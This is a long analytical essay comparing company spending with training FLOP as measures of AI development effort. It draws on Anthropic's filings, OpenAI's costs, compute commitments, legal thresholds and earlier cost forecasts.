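Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its development effort because it includes losses that involve no cash leaving the company. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When its valuation rose, the shares it owed became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Over nine months the net loss reached $104 billion, more than five times what Anthropic spent on computing.

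### Research or customer service?

The same chips can train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so the company has to divide their cost between the two uses. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a month, customers use half of the chip-hours, researchers use 30%, and 20% are idle. If the company splits the idle time in proportion to use, research costs $37.5 million. If it treats the idle chips as a reserve for customers' busy periods, research costs $30 million. If it charges all the idle time to research, research costs $50 million.

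Companies have a motive to classify computing costs as research rather than as a cost of serving customers. Doing so raises gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, which investors watch closely. Similarly, a company could classify computing for users who pay nothing as either a cost of the service or marketing.

The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai group costs by purpose. They count computing for research under research and development and computing for customers under cost of sales, so outsiders could calculate the two companies' spending shares. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line groups costs by what the company bought, so it includes both kinds of computing. To compare it with the Chinese companies' figures, one has to add their two computing items together. Comparing Anthropic's line with Z.ai's research computing alone would make Anthropic's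 research spending look larger than it is.

OpenAI's accounts are harder to use because it hasn't published them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 figures public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs, and about 81% of the cost of revenue, went to Microsoft. The roughly $17 billion paid to Microsoft is an unreliable measure of OpenAI's computing bill, because OpenAI has reportedly also owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which would be $2.6 billion, and it buys computing from other companies too.

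Epoch AI's database has separate labels for computing used in research and computing used to serve customers, but its sources often don't give enough detail to tell the two apart. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's 2022 spending. The source reports a single sum of $416 million for "computing and data", so the entry has both computing labels and a third for data. Epoch AI rates specific figures from official sources as "Confident" and credible press reports based on insiders as "Likely". Those ratings concern whether the number is right, so they don't show whether a company divides its total in a way that no other company would.

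### When the supplier is also an investor

AI developers often buy computing from companies that own part of them. Amazon had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes by the end of 2025, according to capefearadvisors, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Amazon committed an additional $25 billion in equity in April 2026.

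If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records a $5 billion expense and Amazon records $5 billion in revenue. Little net cash has changed hands, but Anthropic has used real computing. The expense is a fair measure of that computing if Anthropic paid the price an unrelated customer would pay. Anthropic may have paid more, because an investor can overpay for shares and earn the money back by overcharging for computing. The expense is also weaker evidence of how much outsiders are willing to risk on AI, because Amazon is both the investor and the seller.

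Some investments aren't made entirely in cash. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was cloud computing. A developer that receives computing this way should record an expense when it uses it, but the expense won't appear in its cash spending. Suppliers can also offer customers their own shares. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a token price, in stages as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips. This is in effect a discount, so the chips' list price overstates their cost to OpenAI.

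Adding up several companies' figures can count the same chips more than once. One financing vehicle, described by capefearadvisors, borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The purchase appears in the vehicle's accounts, the lease in Anthropic's, and the sale in a supplier's revenue. The link is easy to miss because Broadcom, which guarantees $29 billion of the debt, identifies the beneficiary only as "a customer" in its filing, though it names Anthropic in its press release.

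According to its prospectus, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, rents capacity in its two Colossus clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. An analyst who used SpaceX's capital spending to estimate the effort behind its Grok models would include chips that Anthropic rents, and would count those chips twice if they also counted Anthropic's expenses.

### Pay in shares

Companies normally record a share award at its value on the day it is granted, which is the better measure of effort. They spread that value over the years the employee must stay to keep the shares.

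Many private companies grant employees shares on the condition that the company goes public or is sold. They record no expense for these shares until that happens, then record the expense for all the past work at once. Uber recorded $3.9 billion of stock-based pay in the quarter of its 2019 stock-market listing, most of it for work done in earlier years. An outsider comparing staff costs just before and after such a listing would wrongly conclude that effort had increased enormously.

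Adjusted profit excludes the expense of stock-based pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. The $2.3 billion gap is an upper limit on stock-based pay for those six months, because the adjustment also excludes charitable donations made in shares. In the third quarter, adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars even as the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

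The unadjusted expense is the better starting point for measuring effort, because researchers paid in shares work as much as those paid in cash. It is reasonable to subtract the donation charges.

### Exchange rates

MiniMax reports in US dollars and Z.ai in Chinese yuan. The market exchange rate has been fairly stable, so the choice of conversion date makes little difference. A billion yuan is $139 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar and $143 million at 7.0.

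Converting by purchasing power makes a much bigger difference. A dollar's worth of ordinary goods and services in the United States costs roughly 3.5 yuan in China, and at that rate a billion yuan comes to $286 million. This rate is better for salaries because it better reflects how much work the money buys. The market rate is right for imported chips, since a Chinese company has to pay world prices or more for them. Using one rate for the whole budget will distort the cost of either staff or computing.

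### Commitments and spending

The largest figures in the news are usually commitments to future spending. Tully counted $630 billion in Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts, and Parekh got about $800 billion from the same October filing by adding up the commitments to each partner. A week later, the amended filing listed $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases that hadn't begun. Part of the increase from $800 billion came from new commitments, since the one to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

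None of these totals is a good measure of current effort. The $895.4 billion is 48 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, only about half of it falls due before 2031, and nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Contracts that long are mostly for sites and power, such as a 20-year lease of a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky, and the chips at those sites will change several times.

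The most useful number for a forecaster is the $69.8 billion due under Anthropic's contracts within twelve months of September 30. Third-quarter spending was $39 billion at an annual rate, so the contracts already imply a large increase. Actual spending could be lower if suppliers deliver late and delay the bills, or higher if Anthropic buys more short-term computing.

Some commitments are also easy to cancel. Tully puts the non-cancellable share of the $630 billion at 70%, or $441 billion. The SpaceX contract runs until May 2029 and would cost $45 billion over three years at $1.25 billion a month. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion.

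### What the filings settle

Before October 2026, nearly everything known about Anthropic's finances came from investors' documents and press reports. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected the published figures before the filing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a third-quarter margin that Bloomberg had reported. The last row compares Epoch AI's figure for 2025, which came from a projection in the press, with a total calculated from the filing.

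| Figure | Before the filing | From the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion (projected) | $11.6 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million (projected) | $974 million |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% | 15% |
| Computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion (projected) | About $7.4 billion |

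Anthropic spent $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Fourth-quarter revenue was $2.0 billion, and Tully reports that Anthropic earned just under 70 cents for each dollar of infrastructure cost that quarter, which implies another $3.0 billion in spending and a total of about $7.4 billion for the year. The press projection was therefore about 8% too low, although the filing's category may be slightly broader.

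Press reports of revenue and computing costs were accurate enough for most forecasts. Reported profit was much less accurate because profit is a small difference between large revenue and large costs, so a revenue figure that is 6% too low can cut it nearly in half. Press reports are therefore more reliable for estimating how much a company spends than for judging whether it earns the money back.

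Auditors have checked only the annual accounts, so every 2026 figure above is unaudited. Audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, which replaces the much looser $9 billion "run rate" that circulated at the end of that year. A run rate scales about a month of recent sales up to a full year, so for a company growing this fast it can be twice the actual revenue.

Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, how many tokens its models process, or how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered. Without knowing the chip-hours or the price of each contract, nobody can convert the compute line into FLOP with any precision.

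The accounts also don't show what one model cost. A final training run at Grok 4's estimated $490 million would make up 5% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense in the third quarter. Doubling or canceling such a run would change the quarterly total by less than changes in short-term rents do. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic spent about $7 billion on computing in a year, but anyone who wants the cost of a particular Claude model still has to calculate it from chip-hours or FLOP.

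### Making two companies comparable

1. Use the same months for both companies, and note which figures are audited, unaudited or projected.
2. Decide whether the question concerns cash paid, resources used or money promised, and don't mix them.
3. Add depreciation and lease costs, including the interest on finance leases, to cloud expenses. Leave capex out of that total, or the hardware counts twice.
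4. Recalculate depreciation with one service life for both. Five years is a reasonable default.
5. Compare total computing if either company doesn't separate research from serving customers. If both do, check where they put idle chips and free users.
6. Include stock-based pay, but remove catch-up charges for earlier years, donations and changes in the value of financing instruments.
7. Add computing received as credits, subtract capacity rented out to others, and look for discounts paid in shares.
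8. Convert computing at market exchange rates and salaries by purchasing power, then adjust both for inflation.

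## When spending is the better indicator

Company accounts, though flawed, are more useful than FLOP counts for some forecasting questions. The argument for measuring spending is that budgets limit how much computing a company can use, that companies spend money long before the chips run, and that a dollar total can include inputs that FLOP leaves out. Each of these claims holds only under certain conditions, and some of those conditions failed in 2026.

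### Whether money or chips run out first

A company's budget should determine how fast it scales up training, because it can only use chips it can pay for. Investors also rarely fund several years of growth at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they pay for one step, see what the resulting product earns, and decide on the next, because a disappointing thousandfold expansion would be ruinous. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

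But money may not be the scarcest input. Suppose developers' combined budgets grow 3.5-fold in a year and chipmakers can deliver only 2.5 times as much computing. The price of computing then rises by 40%, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. A single company can still get more computing by outbidding the others, so its spending remains informative about its own capacity. But companies can't all outbid one another, so the industry's total spending isn't informative about its total capacity.

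Anthropic's expansion suggests that money was not the tightest limit for the leading developers in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, with $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program in November 2025, and lenders committed much of the money before revenue took off. Broadcom or Google backs most of the debt in case payments stop. But investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without that backing, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt.

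The Information instead called capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. At Jensen Huang's upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centers that McKinsey expects the world to need by 2030 could cost about $7 trillion. Smaller cloud companies borrow heavily to build, so they would feel a shortage of capital before Anthropic did. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of even the largest companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

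The two views are compatible if they apply to different periods. Over a few months, the number of chips is nearly fixed, and more money mainly raises the price of using them. Over several years, money pays for the factories and power plants that remove the shortage, so budgets affect how much compute is available.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much more AI companies can spend. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Together they spend about $90 billion a year on computing, counting OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. They can't increase this spending much faster than revenue for long without outside money.

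Spending also shows how much a company is willing to risk, but only if it could have spent more. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we're spending somewhat less than some of the other players". Kim quotes this remark in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* as evidence that Anthropic had underestimated demand. Lenders were offering Anthropic tens of billions around that time, so it was spending less out of caution. By the third quarter, it was paying a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing. That shows it was willing to pay more, but the premium itself accounted for part of the increase in the bill.

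### How much warning money gives

FLOP estimates usually arrive after a model's release. Financial commitments can come years earlier, and the larger the project, the longer the warning. Epoch AI's article on lead times gives these estimates of how long it takes to turn money into usable computing:

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
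| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lenders committed the money for Anthropic's chips in early 2026 and release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion scheduled for release by summer 2027. Someone following the debt market could therefore see the expansion coming more than a year before most of the chips were running, while FLOP estimates would be available only after Anthropic had trained and released a model on those chips.

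The warning can be false, because planned spending may not happen. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes old partnerships fading as new ones form, and many agreements set only an upper limit. Anthropic's deal with AMD, for instance, is for "up to" 2 gigawatts of chips. A plan that lenders have financed deserves more weight than a signed contract with an exit clause, and a contract deserves more than an announcement, which is as far as Altman's $7 trillion plan got.

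Dates can also move in either direction. Epoch AI's lead-time article expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. (H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.)

Commitments also don't show how the chips will be used. xAI built its Colossus 1 data center to train Grok, but the data center's owner now rents it to Anthropic. An observer could have correctly predicted from the spending on the building that the capacity would exist, but not which company's models would benefit.

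### Adding up chips, experiments and people

A developer can improve a model with a longer training run, more experiments, better researchers or custom training problems. Of the two measures, only spending counts all of these in the same unit. If a company pays experts $100 million to write and grade problems for reinforcement learning, the company's FLOP count barely changes, even though the problems may improve the model more than another $100 million of computing would.

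A spending total depends on what a company's accounts include. For instance, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this computing would raise OpenAI's 2025 total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Comparing the two companies' 2025 bills would therefore understate OpenAI's.

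Capital spending combines even more kinds of expense. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend in 2026 goes to data-center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. That total may therefore rise without adding much computing capacity in the same year.

These problems matter less for comparing one company's spending over time. If its accounting always leaves out 25% of spending, the omission doesn't change the growth rate. Spending totals are therefore more reliable for judging whether a company is increasing its effort than for ranking it against others.

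### GPT-5 used less training compute while research spending rose

OpenAI's 2025 models are the clearest case of spending and the latest model's training compute moving in opposite directions. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

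The explanation is how OpenAI divided training between pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behavior and, since late 2024, its ability to reason through problems. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reasoning methods made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

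Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would give the same result, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures aren't estimates of what GPT-5 cost, and the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies from one test to another.

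OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do so while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5 in August 2025, and it beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, an increase of 80%. The 2024 figure assumes that OpenAI spread part of that year's cost over two years. If it used four years instead, the 2024 total would be $7 billion and the increase 29%. A forecaster who looked only at the FLOP of OpenAI's newest flagship would have concluded that the company was scaling back.

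This example supports dollars less than it appears to, because it compares one model's FLOP with a whole company's spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. About half of its compute went to research and training that year, and a larger share in 2024. If that share fell from 70% to 50%, research capacity still more than tripled. A FLOP count of all OpenAI's research would therefore have risen too, and faster than spending did. Dollars have a practical advantage because investors and the press learn about research budgets, while no developer publishes the FLOP of its experiments.

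### What later models used

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the fall in training compute would be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it equals pre-training compute after eight months. Tripling it from then on makes total training compute much larger, so GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

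OpenAI's disclosures support that. GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that the GPUs were Blackwell chips and that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

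OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, so its total FLOP is unknown. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Blackwell chips do about 9 × 10^19 useful operations a second, or 7 × 10^26 in 90 days. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of the ranges assumed earlier for its chips and training time, the Blackwell chips would have passed that total in about five weeks.

Outsiders' guesses are hard to reconcile with this. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If GPT-5.5 was that large and Astra was larger still, Astra must have trained for more than five months or used 8-bit arithmetic for much of its training. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these happened, or whether the guess is too high.

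A forecaster couldn't work out how large Astra was from OpenAI's total spending. At $4.50 per chip-hour, which is the earlier $2 adjusted for the faster chip, a 90-day run costs about $1 billion, or 2% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. The run could have been half or twice as long without visibly changing the company's total, so the forecaster needs the number of chips and the number of days.

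### Why developers' spending outgrows the supply of chips

In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth of compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold grows by only 2.5× a year. The difference has to come from some mix of a larger share of the world's chips and a higher price for each unit of computing:

growth in spending = growth in world capacity × change in share × change in price

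The 2.5× refers to chips sold each quarter. Installed capacity tripled in 2025, but it will grow at the same rate as sales if sales keep growing steadily. With 2.5× for world capacity, the change in each company's share depends on what happened to the price of an H100-equivalent hour:

| Price change in a year | Anthropic's share of world capacity | OpenAI's share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
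| Down 25% | 2.1 times as large | 1.6 times as large |
| Unchanged | 1.6 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
| Up 30% | 1.2 times as large | 8% smaller |

The first row best fits OpenAI up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the company's disclosed data center power to calculate that its computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If spending tripled while capacity quadrupled, each unit of computing became 25% cheaper, so higher prices don't explain any of the growth in spending. World capacity tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third that year, less than the row suggests.

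The last row describes what happened to many renters in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% that year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. A company in a hurry may pay far more than usual. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That would be up to $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour for Colossus 1 alone, and the true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. OpenAI paid an average of only about $2 in 2025, based on its reported $16 billion cloud bill and an average of roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

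Anthropic's computing bill was 4.7 times as large in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. At the 50% premium assumed earlier, short-term computing raised the average price Anthropic paid by 20%. If long-contract prices stayed the same, the 4.7× breaks down into 2.5× from growth in the world's computing capacity, 1.6× from Anthropic's larger share of that capacity, and 1.2× from the premium. If long contracts became cheaper, as OpenAI's computing did in earlier years, Anthropic's share grew by more than 1.6×.

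The premium hardly matters over a longer period. Anthropic's spending rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. A 20% premium at the end of that period adds only 6% a year to the growth rate. The long trend therefore mostly reflects more chips, but prices matter when a forecaster looks at a single year or quarter.

AI companies can't keep increasing their compute indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Well before then, either their growth would have to slow or the whole industry's would have to speed up. A forecast that extends growth of 4× a year into the 2030s implicitly assumes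 that the industry will speed up.

### What FLOP does better

The strongest argument for FLOP is that it predicts performance. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's size and training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 fitted this one:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

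The first term is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. When a developer divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute^-0.15, so ten times as much compute cuts it by about 30%. The formula doesn't include prices, so a run of 10^26 FLOP should reach the same loss whether it costs $140 million or $211 million.

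The relation also seems to hold for test scores, as long as the methods stay the same. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Given ten times the pre-training compute, the trend correctly predicted GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 or slightly underestimated it. The sample is small, and OpenAI never disclosed the compute for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Still, GPT-4.5, which many people took as proof that scaling had stopped, did about as well as its FLOP implied.

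FLOP is also easier than dollars to compare across countries and years. Apart from differences in number format, an operation in China in 2026 is the same as one in California in 2022, so comparing them requires no exchange rate, inflation index or depreciation schedule. Researchers can calculate FLOP without access to anyone's financial accounts.

This makes FLOP convenient for forecasting questions that need a definite answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* concerns a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers' statements decide the answer. If there are none, Epoch AI's estimates decide it, or experts do if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. Under the assumptions above, Astra would have passed that threshold if it trained for more than about 130 days. Even with a precise definition, the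 answer may depend on a guess about one undisclosed number.

When developers don't disclose how many FLOP they used, spending can even help to estimate the number. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is more precise than Anthropic's FLOP figure, which is only an upper limit.

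### Better algorithms escape both measures

Neither measure reflects improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each operation. For example, according to estimates in the LessWrong post, a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token gets as much from its training compute as a conventional model would from three times the compute. For a model that uses a thirtieth, the figure is six times. A developer that switched from the first design to the second would therefore get twice as much from its compute, with no change in FLOP or spending.

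GPT-5 benefited from an even larger saving, so a forecaster comparing models across several years needs a separate estimate of efficiency. Research spending has a slight advantage here because it includes the experiments developers run to find better methods. But it doesn't measure how much those experiments improved efficiency.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have had to choose between the two measures, and some have combined them.

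| Law | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the strictest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million |
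| RAISE Act, as later amended | 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million, as in California |

FLOP suits these laws because legislators want to identify models that may be dangerous, and compute is a rough sign of capability. A developer can calculate the compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

A fixed FLOP threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. These counts include only notable models that each had a new training run, so a regulator would have more models to oversee than the counts suggest.

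A cost threshold rises automatically in FLOP terms as computing gets cheaper, without a new vote. SB 1047 would have covered only training runs that cost more than $100 million, with the computing valued at average cloud prices when training began. At $2 per H100-hour, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million and would have been covered. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the same run would cost less than $100 million within a year. After four years, only runs above about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost enough to be covered.

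The amount of compute needed to reach the law's dollar threshold would also have changed for reasons unrelated to risk. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic would have paid $70 million for the same number of operations and would not have been covered. When H100 rental prices rose in 2026, the law would have started to cover some runs that had previously cost too little.

Revenue tests avoid these problems because revenue appears in a company's accounts, so nobody needs to estimate the price of a training run. They mainly limit the heaviest duties to large companies. But revenue is a poor measure of development effort. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and stay below the revenue limit. SB 53 would still apply some duties to it, because the law's compute test does not depend on revenue.

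### How forecasters combine the two

Long-range forecasts of training compute usually start from money and convert it into FLOP:

largest run's FLOP = research compute spending × largest run's share × FLOP per dollar

OpenAI might spend half of its $50 billion budget for 2026 on research, the same share as in 2025. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of the company's research compute spending in 2024, and 8% of $25 billion is $2 billion. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a dollar buys 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP, so the forecast for a model given that share is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

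That is twice the estimate for a 90-day Astra run. The run may have been longer, or the largest run's share of OpenAI's budget may have fallen as the budget grew. The difference is well within the method's uncertainty. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3, giving a range of about 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

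Epoch AI's threshold projections use a version that needs no spending share. They multiply the purchase price of the largest cluster by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the training run, then use the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many smaller models will accompany the largest one. Most of the uncertainty comes from spending. In 2030, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, a 33-fold range. Five years of chip improvement at 49% a year instead of 33% raises the FLOP by a factor of only 1.8.

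Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but they can't keep lengthening at that rate. Epoch AI calculates that if a run would take more than roughly nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. It expects this limit to matter from about 2027, after which developers would need more chips to maintain the same growth in compute.

Spending needs a limit too, since any exponential trend will eventually exceed the whole economy. A simple way to add one is to use whichever is lower in each year, the trend or a fixed share of GDP:

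spending in a year = the lower of (current spending × growth rate^years) and (maximum share × GDP)

Cottier's 2023 study used 1% of American GDP, now about $320 billion, as an important threshold for the cost of the most expensive training run. If that cost grew 3.5× a year from Grok 4's estimated $490 million, it would reach the threshold in just over five years. After that, training FLOP would grow only as fast as chips improved and the economy grew, at about 1.5× a year instead of 5×.

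The 1% ceiling is a judgment about what investors or governments would tolerate, not a physical limit. The Apollo program took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, but it wasn't expected to earn the money back. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the slowdown by less than two years if spending grows 3.5× a year, though it also makes the largest run after that point ten times as big.

Applying the ceiling to the right kind of spending is more important. Total AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP, so it had already passed a 1% ceiling. The cost charged to one run is still far below 1%, and the purchase price of the largest cluster is in between. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, 4× growth in their computing would require capital expenditure to more than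 double every year. Three doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current world GDP.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Forecasting question | Most useful measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How well will a model of a known design perform? | Training FLOP | New methods can change the relation |
| Was a new model's training run larger than the last one's? | Training FLOP, or chips × days | Developers may not disclose the length of the run |
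| Will a model fall under the EU, California or New York rules? | Training FLOP | American laws also look at revenue |
| How do models from different years or countries compare in scale? | Training FLOP | Number formats differ |
| Is a company increasing its research effort? | Research spending, including staff | Accounting changes and chip rents |
| Which companies could afford to train a rival? | Acquisition cost, or the cost of a long rental contract | Suppliers may finance the purchase |
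| How much computing will a company have in two years? | Financed commitments, converted into chips | Delays, exit clauses and capacity rented to others |
| How fast is the world's AI computing growing? | Combined speed of the chips sold | Total spending also includes price changes |
| How large could the biggest run be in 2030? | Spending × share × FLOP per dollar | Assumptions about spending matter most |
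| When will the growth in compute slow down? | Spending as a share of revenue and GDP | The ceiling is a matter of judgment |
| How quickly are training methods improving? | Neither; compare test scores at equal FLOP | Developers may train for the tests |

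## How forecasts in dollars turned out

Since 2020, researchers, forecasters and company executives have predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost in a given year, and several of those years have now passed. The most expensive run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, at about $490 million in cloud prices. The data Poleg charts up to July 2026 include no run that cost much more.

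GPT-6 Astra may have cost more than Grok 4, but the length of its training run is unknown. At the earlier estimate of about $1 billion for 90 days, its cost would have passed Grok 4's after about 45 days.

### A billion dollars by 2025

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As part of this, Cotra forecast the most anyone would pay for the computing in one training run. She expected it to be $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and then to double about every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040. Eventually it would level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, growing only as fast as that economy.

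Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains the reasoning behind this path. Cotra worked backward from 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times that, and could borrow against their value, so she concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a project to build transformative AI. She guessed that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

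Cotra priced computing at rental rates and included training runs that developers never release. Grok 4's training cost of $490 million is about half her forecast for 2025, or 40% after adjusting for inflation. That is a good result for a five-year forecast of a cost that doubles or triples each year.

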